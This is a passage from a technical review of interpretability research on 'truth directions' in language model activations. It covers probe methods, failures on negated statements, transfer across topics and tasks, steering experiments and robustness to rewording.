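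Collin Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt took a different approach in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, needs no truth labels. It starts from pairs of statements with opposite truth values, such as "The earth is flat" (x⁺) and "The earth is not flat" (x⁻). The probe gives each statement a number p between 0 and 1, and training makes the following loss as small as possible on average over all pairs:

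loss = (1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. With this term alone, the probe could output 0.5 for everything. The second term, the confidence loss, penalizes that solution. It is the square of the smaller number, so it is zero only when the probe outputs 0 for one of the two statements.

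| Outputs for a pair | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the probe's outputs can't be read as degrees of confidence, because training pushes them towards 0 and 1 even if the model is unsure. The loss also stays the same if the probe swaps its two numbers in every pair, so training can't determine which end of the scale means "true". Researchers have to decide this afterwards, and if they pick whichever option gives the higher accuracy, the accuracy can't fall below 50%.

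Burns and colleagues' probes often exceeded 80% accuracy and were, on average, slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. This suggested that the probes could recover knowledge that the models' outputs did not reflect. However, accuracy was just 62.1% for GPT-J, the only model they tested with the same basic design as the GPT and Llama models.

### The first tests on negations

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe for LLaMA-30B, a Meta model with 60 layers. They added a dataset of 10,000 statements about capital cities and kept the best of ten probes for each test. They then negated statements about scientific facts and companies, producing sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent. "Affirmative training" means that the probe was trained only on affirmative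 statements about other subjects. "Some negations" means that the training data also included negated statements about companies when the test was on scientific facts, and vice versa.

| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 81 | 82 | 83 |
| Negated facts, affirmative training | 37 | 37 | 41 |
| Negated facts, some negations | 60 | 57 | 53 |
| Companies | 74 | 77 | 72 |
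| Negated companies, affirmative training | 43 | 46 | 56 |
| Negated companies, some negations | 60 | 63 | 57 |

If the layer-56 probe had ignored the word "not", its accuracy on negated facts would have been about 18%, which is 100% minus its 82% accuracy on affirmative ones. Its actual accuracy was 37%, about a third of the way from 18% to 82%. Some of the loss could have come from "not" raising or lowering all of the scores relative to a fixed cut-off. But on a balanced set, such a shift alone can't bring a probe that ranks statements correctly below 50%. At 37%, the probe marked false negations as true more often than it did true ones.

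The probes trained on some negations did only a little better than chance, even though their training data contained the affirmative version of every test sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably learned a confound. The second test is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. For the test on facts, only about 3% of the training statements were negated (550, added to about 16,000 affirmative ones), so a probe could get nearly all of the negations wrong and still fit its training data well.

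Levinstein and Herrmann compare the problem to that of a classifier trained to tell cows from camels on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. The classifier may learn to recognise grass, and then label a cow on a beach as a camel. They think truth probes are especially prone to this because they need undisputed labels, which rules out sentences such as "France is hexagonal" or a claim about how the minimum wage affects unemployment. The remaining true statements tend to be widely believed and written like encyclopaedia entries. A probe could therefore do very well by detecting that a sentence "is true and contains no negation", or that the scientific community accepts it.

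Adding more negated sentences would remove the first of these confounds but not the others. Some labels may match a confound better than they match the truth. For example, one of the statements about scientific facts was that humans have five senses, which is common in textbooks but not clearly true.

Contrast-consistent search failed in a different way, because the probe learned to detect the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann applied it to pairs made from the same facts and company statements, and got losses of only 0.003 to 0.013 but accuracies of just 50% to 57%. At layer 56, the probe's output averaged 0.99 for affirmative statements and 0.01 for negated ones, although only about half of each were true. A probe that outputs 1 for every affirmative sentence and 0 for every negated one has zero loss but is right only half the time.

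Burns and colleagues had foreseen this solution. To block it, they subtracted the average activation of affirmative statements from each affirmative statement's activation, did the same for negated statements, and rescaled both groups. Levinstein and Herrmann did this too, but it didn't help, possibly because the probes behind their reported figures had a hidden layer of 100 units. Equal averages prevent a linear probe from giving the two groups such different scores, but a probe with a hidden layer can use other differences, such as how widely each group is spread.

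Even a normalisation that hid the word "not" completely would leave a more basic problem, which is that many properties besides truth satisfy the consistency condition. For any statement x and property P, probability theory guarantees that:

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1

A probe for "x is true and most people believe it" can be just as consistent as a probe for truth. Failing a consistency test can therefore show that a probe doesn't detect truth, but passing isn't enough to show that it does.

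### One direction for truth and one that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, argued that language models do have a truth direction that works across negation, and that earlier probes had mixed it with another direction. They used statements on six topics, including the locations of cities, Spanish vocabulary and the classes of animals, and negated each one with "not". They recorded the activations of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct at the final full stop in layer 12, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. They then approximated each activation a as a sum:

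a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average activation of the dataset, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. The position along t_P therefore shows whether the sentence would be true without the word "not", so it is high for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France".

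Bürger and colleagues chose the two directions by least squares, which minimises the total squared distance between the real activations and the approximation. When all four kinds of statement are equally common, the solution is simple. Let d_A be half the difference between the average true and the average false affirmative statement, and let d_N be the same for negated statements. Then:

t_G = (d_A + d_N) / 2 and t_P = (d_A − d_N) / 2

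The earlier two-dimensional toy example has exactly this structure, with t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 3).

The same algebra shows when a probe trained on affirmative statements will fail. A difference-of-means probe points along t_G + t_P, but negated truths and falsehoods differ along t_G − t_P. The gap between their average scores is therefore proportional to:

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

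As in the toy example, the probe transfers to negated statements if t_G is longer than t_P, reverses its labels if t_P is longer, and doesn't separate negated truths from negated falsehoods if t_G and t_P are equally long.

Bürger and colleagues tested the directions by fitting them on five topics and classifying statements from the sixth. The general direction was highly accurate on both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction was accurate on affirmative statements but misclassified nearly all negated ones.

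They then built a classifier around t_G. Because affirmative and negated statements need slightly different cut-offs, they added another direction that marks only whether a statement contains a negation. They also multiplied the scores by the square root of the number of tokens, since longer statements gave weaker readings. This classifier was 93.9% accurate on unseen topics.

But ordinary logistic regression did just as well, at 94.5%, when trained on the same equal mix of affirmative and negated statements. So balanced training data seems to be enough to fix the problem with negation, without the new method. Contrast-consistent search reached 82.3% in the same comparison, so its near-chance accuracy in LLaMA-30B is not inherent to the method.

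The new classifier had a clearer advantage on statements that the model generated itself. On 104 replies from short role-play scenarios, some of which gave the model a reason to lie, it was 95% accurate, compared with 79% for logistic regression. The published version of Bürger and colleagues' paper reports 94% accuracy on both factual statements and generated lies. This success may not extend far. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), which Bürger co-wrote, found that many lie-detection probes fail when models play characters with false beliefs.

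Bürger and colleagues also checked whether two directions were enough. They averaged the activations of true and false statements on each topic and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. For affirmative statements alone, one direction accounted for about 60% of the variation. With negated statements included, it took two directions, which closely matched t_G and t_P (cosine similarities of 0.87 and 0.93). Sentences joined by "and" or "or" added no important third direction.

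After t_G and t_P were removed from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but a direction learned from both affirmative and negated statements no longer transferred to other data. This suggests that these two directions contain most of the information about truth that topics share, and that much of what remains is specific to a topic.

However, the high accuracy of t_G doesn't prove that the model has a general code for truth. Suppose a model used two unrelated codes, with affirmative statements at (1, 0) if true and (−1, 0) if false, and negated statements at (0, 1) if true and (0, −1) if false. Least squares would still find a general direction, the sum (1, 1), which gives every true statement a score of 1 and every false statement a score of −1.

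Number comparisons such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two" provide better evidence. True and false comparisons differ only along t_G, which suggests that the general direction is more than a sum of two separate codes, one for affirmative statements and one for negated ones. The comparisons are grammatically affirmative, so a model with two such codes should treat them like other affirmative statements, and the true and false ones would differ along t_P as well.

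### From early to middle layers

Bürger and colleagues based their main analysis on a single layer, whereas Poulis and colleagues examined every layer of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on affirmative sentences about cities classified other affirmative sentences almost perfectly. Its AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovered in the middle layers.

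Poulis and colleagues then measured how much of the truth-related variance each of Bürger's two directions explained. Truth-related variance is the variation in activations that remains after averaging out differences unrelated to truth. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 0.38 of it and the general direction only about 0.1. At layer 12, they explained about 0.33 each. By layer 16, the general direction explained more than the polarity-sensitive direction, whose share was falling.

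These shares closely fit the pattern of reversal and recovery. If t_G and t_P are at right angles and each share is proportional to the squared length of its direction, the cosine of the angle between the affirmative and the negated truth direction is:

(|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²)

At layer 7 the cosine between the two directions is (0.1 − 0.38) / (0.1 + 0.38), or about −0.58, so they are about 126 degrees apart. At layer 12 they are at right angles, and in later layers they move closer together. The calculation is rough, partly because Poulis and colleagues trained their probes by logistic regression, but it predicts a reversal in early layers and successful transfer later.

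Layer 12 is also the layer Bürger and colleagues chose. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure found there reflects a transition in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. This seems right, but it doesn't refute the most important part of Bürger's claim, that models have a general code for truth. The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements are at right angles at layer 12, as they would be if the two codes were unrelated, so it is a poor place to distinguish a general code from two separate ones. Later layers provide stronger evidence for a general code, because there a probe can classify negated statements without having been trained on any.

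It is less clear what the early layers represent. Poulis and colleagues write that early probes primarily capture sentence polarity. But a probe that detected only the presence of "not" would give all affirmative sentences the same score. Theirs separated true affirmative sentences from false ones almost perfectly, so it must have detected something about whether the city and the country belong together. That could be a stored fact about where the city is, or only a tendency for the two names to occur in the same texts. These two explanations nearly always predict the same result for simple sentences about cities. Sentences such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia", where the names are closely associated but the claim is false, would help to distinguish them.

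The difference between early and middle layers also can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results. They probed layers 52 to 60 out of 60 because they expected a model to evaluate truth only after processing the grammar. If LLaMA-30B had developed in the same way as Llama-3.1-8B, their probes should have transferred. Their experiment differed in several other ways, including the type of probe, the older model, and the use of the last word instead of the full stop, although the choice of token made little difference in their initial tests.

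### Stronger and weaker models

Bao and colleagues argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that whether probes transfer to negated statements depends most on the model. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about each of Bürger's six topics and tested them on the negated versions of the same statements. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The type of probe made almost no difference in the more capable models.

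A control experiment tested whether the probes were creating the distinction between true and false themselves. New probes trained on affirmative statements about animals, using Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.58 on held-out statements. With the model's real weights, the AUROC was 1.0 for every kind of probe.

Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a successful transfer. A probe whose scores were unrelated to truth would pass this test about half the time. If the topics were independent, it would pass on at least four of the six about a third of the time (22/64), so the success counts alone for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B are weak evidence of a consistent direction. The failure on all six topics in Llama-2-7B is more informative, because such a probe would fail all six only once in 64 attempts. This suggests that the probe's scores tended to be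 reversed in that model.

The choice of layer makes the comparison harder to interpret. For each model, Bao and colleagues used the layer where true and false statements were easiest to separate. In Llama-3.1-8B, this was again layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong and, according to the algebra, transfer should be poor. The same model might have succeeded on all six topics a few layers later. Part of the apparent effect of capability could therefore come from how far each model's representation had shifted from polarity-sensitive to general by the chosen layer.

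A model can also fail this test and still have a general truth direction. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-1.5B. At layer 14 of 28, a direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.98 on other affirmative statements but 0.08 on negated ones. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415. Yet a general direction, calculated from the sum of the two, had an AUROC of 0.95 on negated statements about facts left out of the fitting.

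By Bao and colleagues' criterion, Qwen2.5-1.5B would have no consistent truth direction. Their results better support the narrower claim that the direction learned from affirmative statements lies closer to the general truth direction in more capable models. Qwen fits this pattern because its affirmative direction was still reversed halfway through the network, while Llama-3.1-8B's had recovered by the middle layers.

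Most of Vicidomini's study measures how much of a model's information about truth fits on a single axis. Vicidomini compared 14 models from six families, with up to about three billion parameters, using pairs of affirmative statements such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The axis is the main direction along which the activations in each pair differ. Truth labels are needed only to decide which end of the axis to call true. On 250 pairs of less familiar facts, the axis scored between 0.62 and 0.88 depending on the model, while a linear probe that could use every direction scored between 0.64 and 0.90. Since all of these pairs were affirmative, the comparison doesn't show that a single axis also works for negated statements.

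Vicidomini also applied the method to a mixture of affirmative and negated pairs in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The main axis nearly matched the polarity-sensitive direction (cosine 0.96) and was only weakly aligned with the general truth direction (cosine 0.16). Methods that find the strongest pattern without truth labels can therefore pick the wrong direction even when a general truth direction exists.

### The best explanation of the reversal

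For Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the evidence suggests that a poor probe explains the failure on negated statements. Researchers can correct the failure by training the probe on a balanced mix of affirmative and negated sentences at the same layer, or on affirmative sentences alone at a later layer. Neither change alters the model, so neither should have worked if the model had no belief about negated statements. Context-bound belief also explains the results poorly, because one direction separates true from false sentences of both kinds, and there is no sign that the model uses separate sets of true-or-false judgments for them.

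These results don't show that the model relies on the information the probes read, and Bao and colleagues did not test whether the truth direction affects a model's answers. A simple check would be to ask each model whether "Paris is not in France" is true and compare its answer with the probe reading at each layer. If a model answered correctly while the reading at an early layer was reversed, that reading would not reflect the model's final judgment of the statement.

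Llama-2-7B is a less clear case, because a probe's failure to transfer doesn't by itself show that the model has no belief about negated statements. Even if it had none, it might still have a belief about where Paris is. Someone learning English who keeps missing the word "not" will agree that "Paris is not in France" without being wrong about where Paris is.

Levinstein and Herrmann's broader objection also still applies to probes that handle negation correctly. Balanced training data rules out the possibility that a probe tracks "true and contains no negation", but not that it tracks "commonly believed". Most people believe that Paris is in France and disbelieve that it is not, so a probe for common belief would classify both sentences correctly. To distinguish it from a truth probe, researchers need statements where common belief differs from the truth and they know the model has the right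 answer.

### Whether an early-layer reading can be a belief

At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on affirmative sentences gives high scores to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". These scores are incoherent as a measure of what the model believes, because the two sentences contradict each other. Reversing the sign of the score for sentences containing "not" would make the scores coherent, but it wouldn't show that the model itself has judged the negated sentence false at layer 7.

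Levinstein and Herrmann explain the difference with a story about a man who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle. The uncle is always wrong, so the man predicts the opposite of what his uncle says and is always right. The man's forecasts depend entirely on what his uncle tells him, but they are not his uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares according to his own forecasts. Likewise, a probe can turn a model's activations into correct labels that play no part in what the model does. Such labels would fail the standard of use that Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed.

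The early reading may still reveal a belief about where Paris is, even if it does not show whether the model treats the whole sentence as true. It indicates whether Paris and France match, which the model needs to compute before it can process "not". Suppose researchers removed this match from the layer-7 activation, and the model then rejected "Paris is in France" and accepted "Paris is not in France". This would be good evidence that the early activation is part of a belief about Paris, because the later layers would be using the match as information about where Paris is. If the change only made the model less likely to mention Paris and France together, the early reading would be better described as word association.

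In either case, the reversal between early and middle layers is not a change of belief, because layers are successive stages in processing one sentence. Similarly, a person adding up a bill reaches several subtotals without believing each one to be the price of the meal. A verdict is stable only if the results of this processing agree across contexts.

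## New topics and harder tasks

A truth direction that works on negated sentences would still fail the standard of uniformity if it applied only to geography. There is good evidence that larger models come close to meeting that standard for short statements of fact. The evidence is more mixed for questions that a model answers in its own words and for statements whose truth it has to work out. A low probe score on the latter may mean that the model has not determined whether they are true.

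### Simple statements on different topics

Marks and Tegmark made the first strong case for a general truth direction. They tested whether a language model represents truth the same way in statements with different topics and structures. To keep gaps in the model's knowledge from affecting the results, they used statements it was very likely to understand, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Each dataset had a fixed template. One gave the locations of cities, another gave the meanings of Spanish words, and two more compared numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, one with "larger than" and the other with "smaller than". Further datasets negated the statements about cities and words, or joined two statements about cities with "and" or "or".

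They took care to remove easy clues. For each false statement about a city, they drew the wrong country at random, in proportion to how often it appeared in the true statements. A sentence ending in "China" was therefore no more likely to be true than one ending in "Peru". In the sentences with "and", each half was true with a probability of 1/√2 (about 0.71), independently of the other, so the whole sentence was true 50% of the time.

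They also built a control dataset of 10,000 nonfactual passages, each ending in the token that LLaMA-13B ranked either most likely or 100th most likely. A probe trained on these passages learns to detect likely text. If it had separated true from false statements as well as the truth probes did, the truth probes might also have been detecting likelihood.

Marks and Tegmark compared LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They plotted each model's activations along the two directions of greatest variance. In the 7B model, number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true comparisons separated clearly from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, true and false statements of both kinds separated along a common direction.

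Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the probes transferred. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, with all three training methods. The probes trained on likely and unlikely text also did well on the translations, where likelihood and truth had a correlation of 0.95, but they did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tended to be less likely than false ones. Marks and Tegmark concluded that larger models represent more abstract concepts, possibly including truth.

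### What wording alone can achieve

A high transfer score is less impressive if a classifier can match it without a language model. In an October 2026 reanalysis, Garg trained classifiers on the text of Marks and Tegmark's statements, using only counts of short runs of words and letters. A truth probe needs to be more accurate than such a classifier.

When Garg trained and tested on the same dataset, the floor was 0.46 for cities, about chance, but 0.99 for "larger than". Word pairs such as "than ninety" show which number comes second, so a classifier can learn from the wording alone to answer "true" when the first number is large and the second is small. We therefore learn little about the model from a probe's success within the "larger than" dataset.

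Transfer between datasets is more informative. The table compares the accuracy of wording alone with that of Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means probes.

| Training data | Test data | Wording alone | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both number comparisons | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
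| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |

The first two results are strong evidence for a general truth direction, because the probes were almost perfect on vocabulary, where wording learned from numbers is useless. The second result also makes likelihood an implausible explanation. Likelihood and truth had a correlation of −0.89 in negated translations, so a probe that followed likelihood would have got most of them wrong.

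The third result shows how much the training data matter. A classifier that labels a statement true when the first number is larger will get every "smaller than" statement wrong, which explains the floor of zero. The 13B probe came close to that floor, although a probe trained on both kinds of comparison in the same model reached 0.97 on Spanish words. So the model had a direction that generalized better, but training on "larger than" statements alone did not find it.

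The 70B model's score of 0.55 is a large improvement on 0.07, but it is still close to guessing. We would expect a score near chance if the truth direction and the direction for which number is larger were about equally strong, by the same algebra that explained reversals on negated statements. The larger model seems to have a relatively stronger truth direction, but a probe can't find it from "larger than" statements alone.

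Probes did not always transfer better in larger models. When probes trained on statements about cities were tested on negated versions, accuracy fell from 0.75 in the 13B model to 0.37 in the 70B model, about the same as the floor. The choice of layer may partly explain this, because Marks and Tegmark probed each model at a single layer and the reversal on negated statements depends on the layer.

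### Making a model accept false statements

A direction that separates true from false statements may not affect the model's answers. To test whether it does, Marks and Tegmark gave each model two Spanish translations labelled TRUE or FALSE and a third to label. They shifted the activations near the end of the third statement along a truth direction, by the distance from an average false statement to an average true one as measured by the probe. Earlier experiments had shown that swapping activations at this position changed the model's answer.

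Let D be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. If D* is the value for false statements after the shift, the size of the effect is:

effect = (D*(false) − D(false)) / (D(true) − D(false))

For example, suppose D is normally −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones. If the shift raises D for false statements to 0.56, the effect is 1.36 / 1.6, or 0.85. An effect of 0 means the shift did nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements as true with as much confidence as it normally has in true ones. Marks and Tegmark also shifted true statements the other way. The table shows the effects for difference-of-means directions.

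| Direction learned from | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negated cities | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Both number comparisons | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from cities could thus make a model treat false translations as true and true ones as false. This is some evidence that the model uses the direction, which is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief. But a direction can classify statements accurately and still have little effect on the model. In the 13B model, the direction from number comparisons classified translations with 97% accuracy but had an effect of only 0.26 when used to make the model treat false ones as true.

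The likelihood direction was a poor truth probe overall, yet it changed the 13B model's answers more than the direction from number comparisons did. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because likelihood and truth are so closely correlated in Spanish translations. Repeating the experiment on negated translations, where they usually conflict, would better test which one the model relies on. The model also only had to write TRUE or FALSE. We would learn more about belief by checking whether a shift changed what the model inferred, for instance whether it used a mistranslated word wrongly in a later sentence.

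### Training on many datasets

Marks and Tegmark's sentences are much simpler than most text that language models process. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for a common direction in more varied material. They began with a probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. In LLaMA-2-7B-chat, the probe's accuracy was 82% on new TruthfulQA questions but averaged 54% on eight other datasets.

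They then trained a probe on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested it on the same eight datasets. These came from three kinds of task left out of training: answering short questions, summarising articles and completing sentences. Average accuracy rose to about 70%, compared with 65% when they asked the model whether each answer was correct. In Mistral-7B, the best probe reached 77%. Adding new kinds of task generally improved the probe, but using more examples from each dataset made little difference, with ten working about as well as 800.

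These results are stronger evidence for a general truth direction than results from a probe trained on every task would be. But the probe combined the outputs of many attention heads (the parts of a layer that carry out attention) from different layers, so it is one rule for decoding truth, as uniformity requires, rather than a single direction at one layer.

The training data also had confounds. GPT-4-turbo wrote the wrong answers for most datasets that didn't already include them, so a probe could score well partly by recognising that model's style. This can't explain the 73% and 71% accuracy on Story Cloze and CoPA, two sentence-completion datasets that came with their own wrong options. But the right answer in those datasets is the more sensible ending to a story or the more plausible cause or effect, so a probe could do well on them by detecting plausibility rather than truth.

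In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao and colleagues trained probes only on short factual statements, as Marks and Tegmark had, and tested them on questions paired with answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes transferred to MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and to the quiz questions of TriviaQA. On MMLU, they had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself. One possible reason is that the model lacks the answers to many exam questions, so the correct labels often don't match what it represents as true and make poor training data.

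They also used a probe to filter the model's own answers to TriviaQA. Without the filter, 55.3% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of all answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. These figures imply that only about 20% of the rejected answers were correct, so the rejections were informative, but also that the probe accepted about 65% of the wrong answers. The model may have believed some of these wrong answers, in which case the probe detected its belief correctly by marking them as true.

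### A model's own answers

The strongest evidence against a general truth direction comes from studies of answers that models generate themselves. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let four models answer questions freely, then trained probes to predict which answers were correct. The choice of token made a large difference. If a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the best place to probe is "Hartford". For Mistral-7B-instruct on TriviaQA, probes had an AUROC of 0.71 at the last token and 0.85 at the answer itself.

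However, their probes transferred only between tasks that needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. On tasks that needed other skills, such as judging whether a film review was positive, the transferred probes did no better than simple measures based on the probabilities of the model's output tokens. Orgad and colleagues concluded that language models encode "multiple, distinct notions of truth".

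In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues compared the directions of such probes on seven datasets. In Qwen 2.5 7B, probes trained on the three sets of general-knowledge questions transferred to one another, but those for biology and mathematics did not transfer well. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, though the pair for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, both sets of general-knowledge questions, was above 0.7. When they forced the probes to use as few of the 3,584 numbers in each activation as possible, most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of the numbers they used. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (October 2026) compared directions for science exam questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA in five models with up to 8 billion parameters, and found even smaller similarities, with none above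 0.31.

"Orthogonal" is too strong for some of these results. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.02. Moderate similarities could therefore reflect a real common component. Ying and colleagues have replied that ordinary cosine similarity is a poor measure here because it ignores how much activations vary in each direction. In Azizian and colleagues' data, the angle between two probes accounted for only about 35% of the variation in how well they transferred.

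They also found that different tasks occupy separate regions of activation space, and suggest that this is why the probes fail. But separate regions alone would not lower a transfer score. The direction that separates correct from incorrect answers has to change too. If the probe's scores for all answers to maths problems shift by the same amount, the ranking of correct and incorrect answers stays the same, and so does the AUROC.

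Their experiments with mixed training data are better evidence against a common code. A probe trained on six of the tasks did considerably worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task, and no weighted sum of the six separate directions matched it either. Yet a probe trained on all seven tasks was nearly as good as the specialised ones, and adding the seven directions together worked about as well. This resembles the earlier toy example, in which a model used two unrelated codes and the sum of their directions still classified everything correctly. A single direction that works on every task in its training data may therefore combine separate codes, which is why performance on tasks left out of training matters so much.

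It is less clear that these are codes for truth. The labels in both studies record whether the model's answer was correct, not whether the model treated it as true. If a model confidently gives the wrong year for a battle, a probe for what it believes should mark the answer as true, while a probe trained on correctness learns to mark it as wrong. To do so, the second probe has to rely on signs that the model is likely to fail, and these may well differ between tasks. For example, a model is more likely to make a mistake about a person whose name is unfamiliar, but unfamiliar names have little to do with mistakes in adding numbers. A model could therefore have a general truth direction along with many separate signs of error.

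This explanation would fit the shared finding of Bao and colleagues, Orgad and colleagues, and Azizian and colleagues that there is some transfer between tasks that depend on recalling facts. But the explanation doesn't account for the cases Orgad and colleagues also found, in which a model encoded the correct answer but repeatedly gave a wrong one. In those cases, the correctness of the output and the model's internal judgment may be closely related.

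### Altered wording

Most of the experiments so far trained a probe on one kind of text and tested it on another. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) instead trained and tested new probes on each altered version of a dataset. If these probes also fail, it can't be because they learned the wrong direction from the original text.

They added typing errors and stray punctuation, changed the word order to resemble the speech of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. They measured how unusual each version was for a model by its perplexity:

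perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

Here N is the number of tokens and P is the probability the model gives to each token, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

On simple true-or-false statements, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's probes started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, which fell as perplexity rose. Translating the statements lowered AUROC more than their perplexity would suggest. Negating them did not have this effect on the more flexible of the two probe types, which supports the view that the probes caused the earlier failures on negated statements. The decline on exam questions was about as steep for the questions the model had originally answered correctly.

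Since the model's own true-or-false judgments also got worse, some of its verdicts probably changed or disappeared. This is stronger evidence of unstable verdicts than a probe's failure to transfer. But some alterations remove information. A typing error that turns "Iran" into "Iraq" can make a true statement false, and automatic translation also introduces errors. Haller and colleagues didn't measure how well a careful reader could judge the altered statements, so part of the decline may be unavoidable.

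The results for larger models also suggest caution in treating a probe's score as the model's own judgment. In the Llama 3.1 family, the activation probe lost accuracy much faster in the 70B model than in smaller ones, while the models' own judgments became slightly more robust with size. If the probe had been reading those judgments accurately, we would expect the two measures to change together. Either the larger model encoded truth in a way that the probe could not read, or the probe was worse at learning from the model's longer activation vectors.

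Dies, Maynard and colleagues (*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, 2025) test stability by keeping the wording of statements fixed and changing which ones count as true, for example by adding some that are neither true nor false. They count how many statements move from "true" to "not true", both in the model's activations and in its answers. They report that stability is associated with how familiar the material is to the model. Comparing activations with answers under the same change is useful here, but redrawing the category of truth is different from placing an unchanged statement in a new context. Statements may move because the boundary of the category is uncertain, even if the model's verdict on each ordinary fact would stay the same across contexts.

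### Counting and arithmetic

Poulis and colleagues kept the subject the same and made the statements harder to verify. Their simplest statements placed one city in one country. A harder set stated how many cities in a list were in a given country, for example that exactly two of Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund were in Germany. Both sets required knowing which country a city is in, but the harder set also required counting.

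In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on single facts transferred well to pairs of facts joined by "and". They also worked on statements about how many of two listed cities are in a country, but did much worse when the list had five cities. The two-city statements may not require counting. The model can judge "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" just by checking that both cities are in France, as it would for a sentence with "and".

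A probe trained on two-city counting still scored only 0.57 on five-city statements, against 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city statements. When Poulis and colleagues trained new probes on lists of three, four and five cities, nearly all of the decline came at three. Length alone would more likely have caused a gradual decline, so the need to count is the more likely cause.

The arithmetic tasks had one, two or three steps, as in "37 + 15 = 52", "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" and "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13". False equations were wrong by at most 10, so they could not be identified just from an answer that was far too large or small. A probe trained on one-step equations worked well on other one-step equations, worse on two-step equations and worse still on three-step ones. Training on two-step equations didn't help much, since that probe scored below 0.65 on three-step ones.

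Yet the one-step probe had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simpler statements about cities. This is surprising if models represent truth separately for arithmetic and geography, as the results of Azizian and colleagues might suggest. But Poulis and colleagues gave the model a finished equation and recorded whether it was true, whereas Azizian and colleagues recorded whether the model had solved a maths problem correctly. One direction may represent the truth of both "37 + 15 = 52" and "Paris is in France", even if the signs that a model will make a mistake differ between algebra and geography.

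### Unfinished computation or a different encoding

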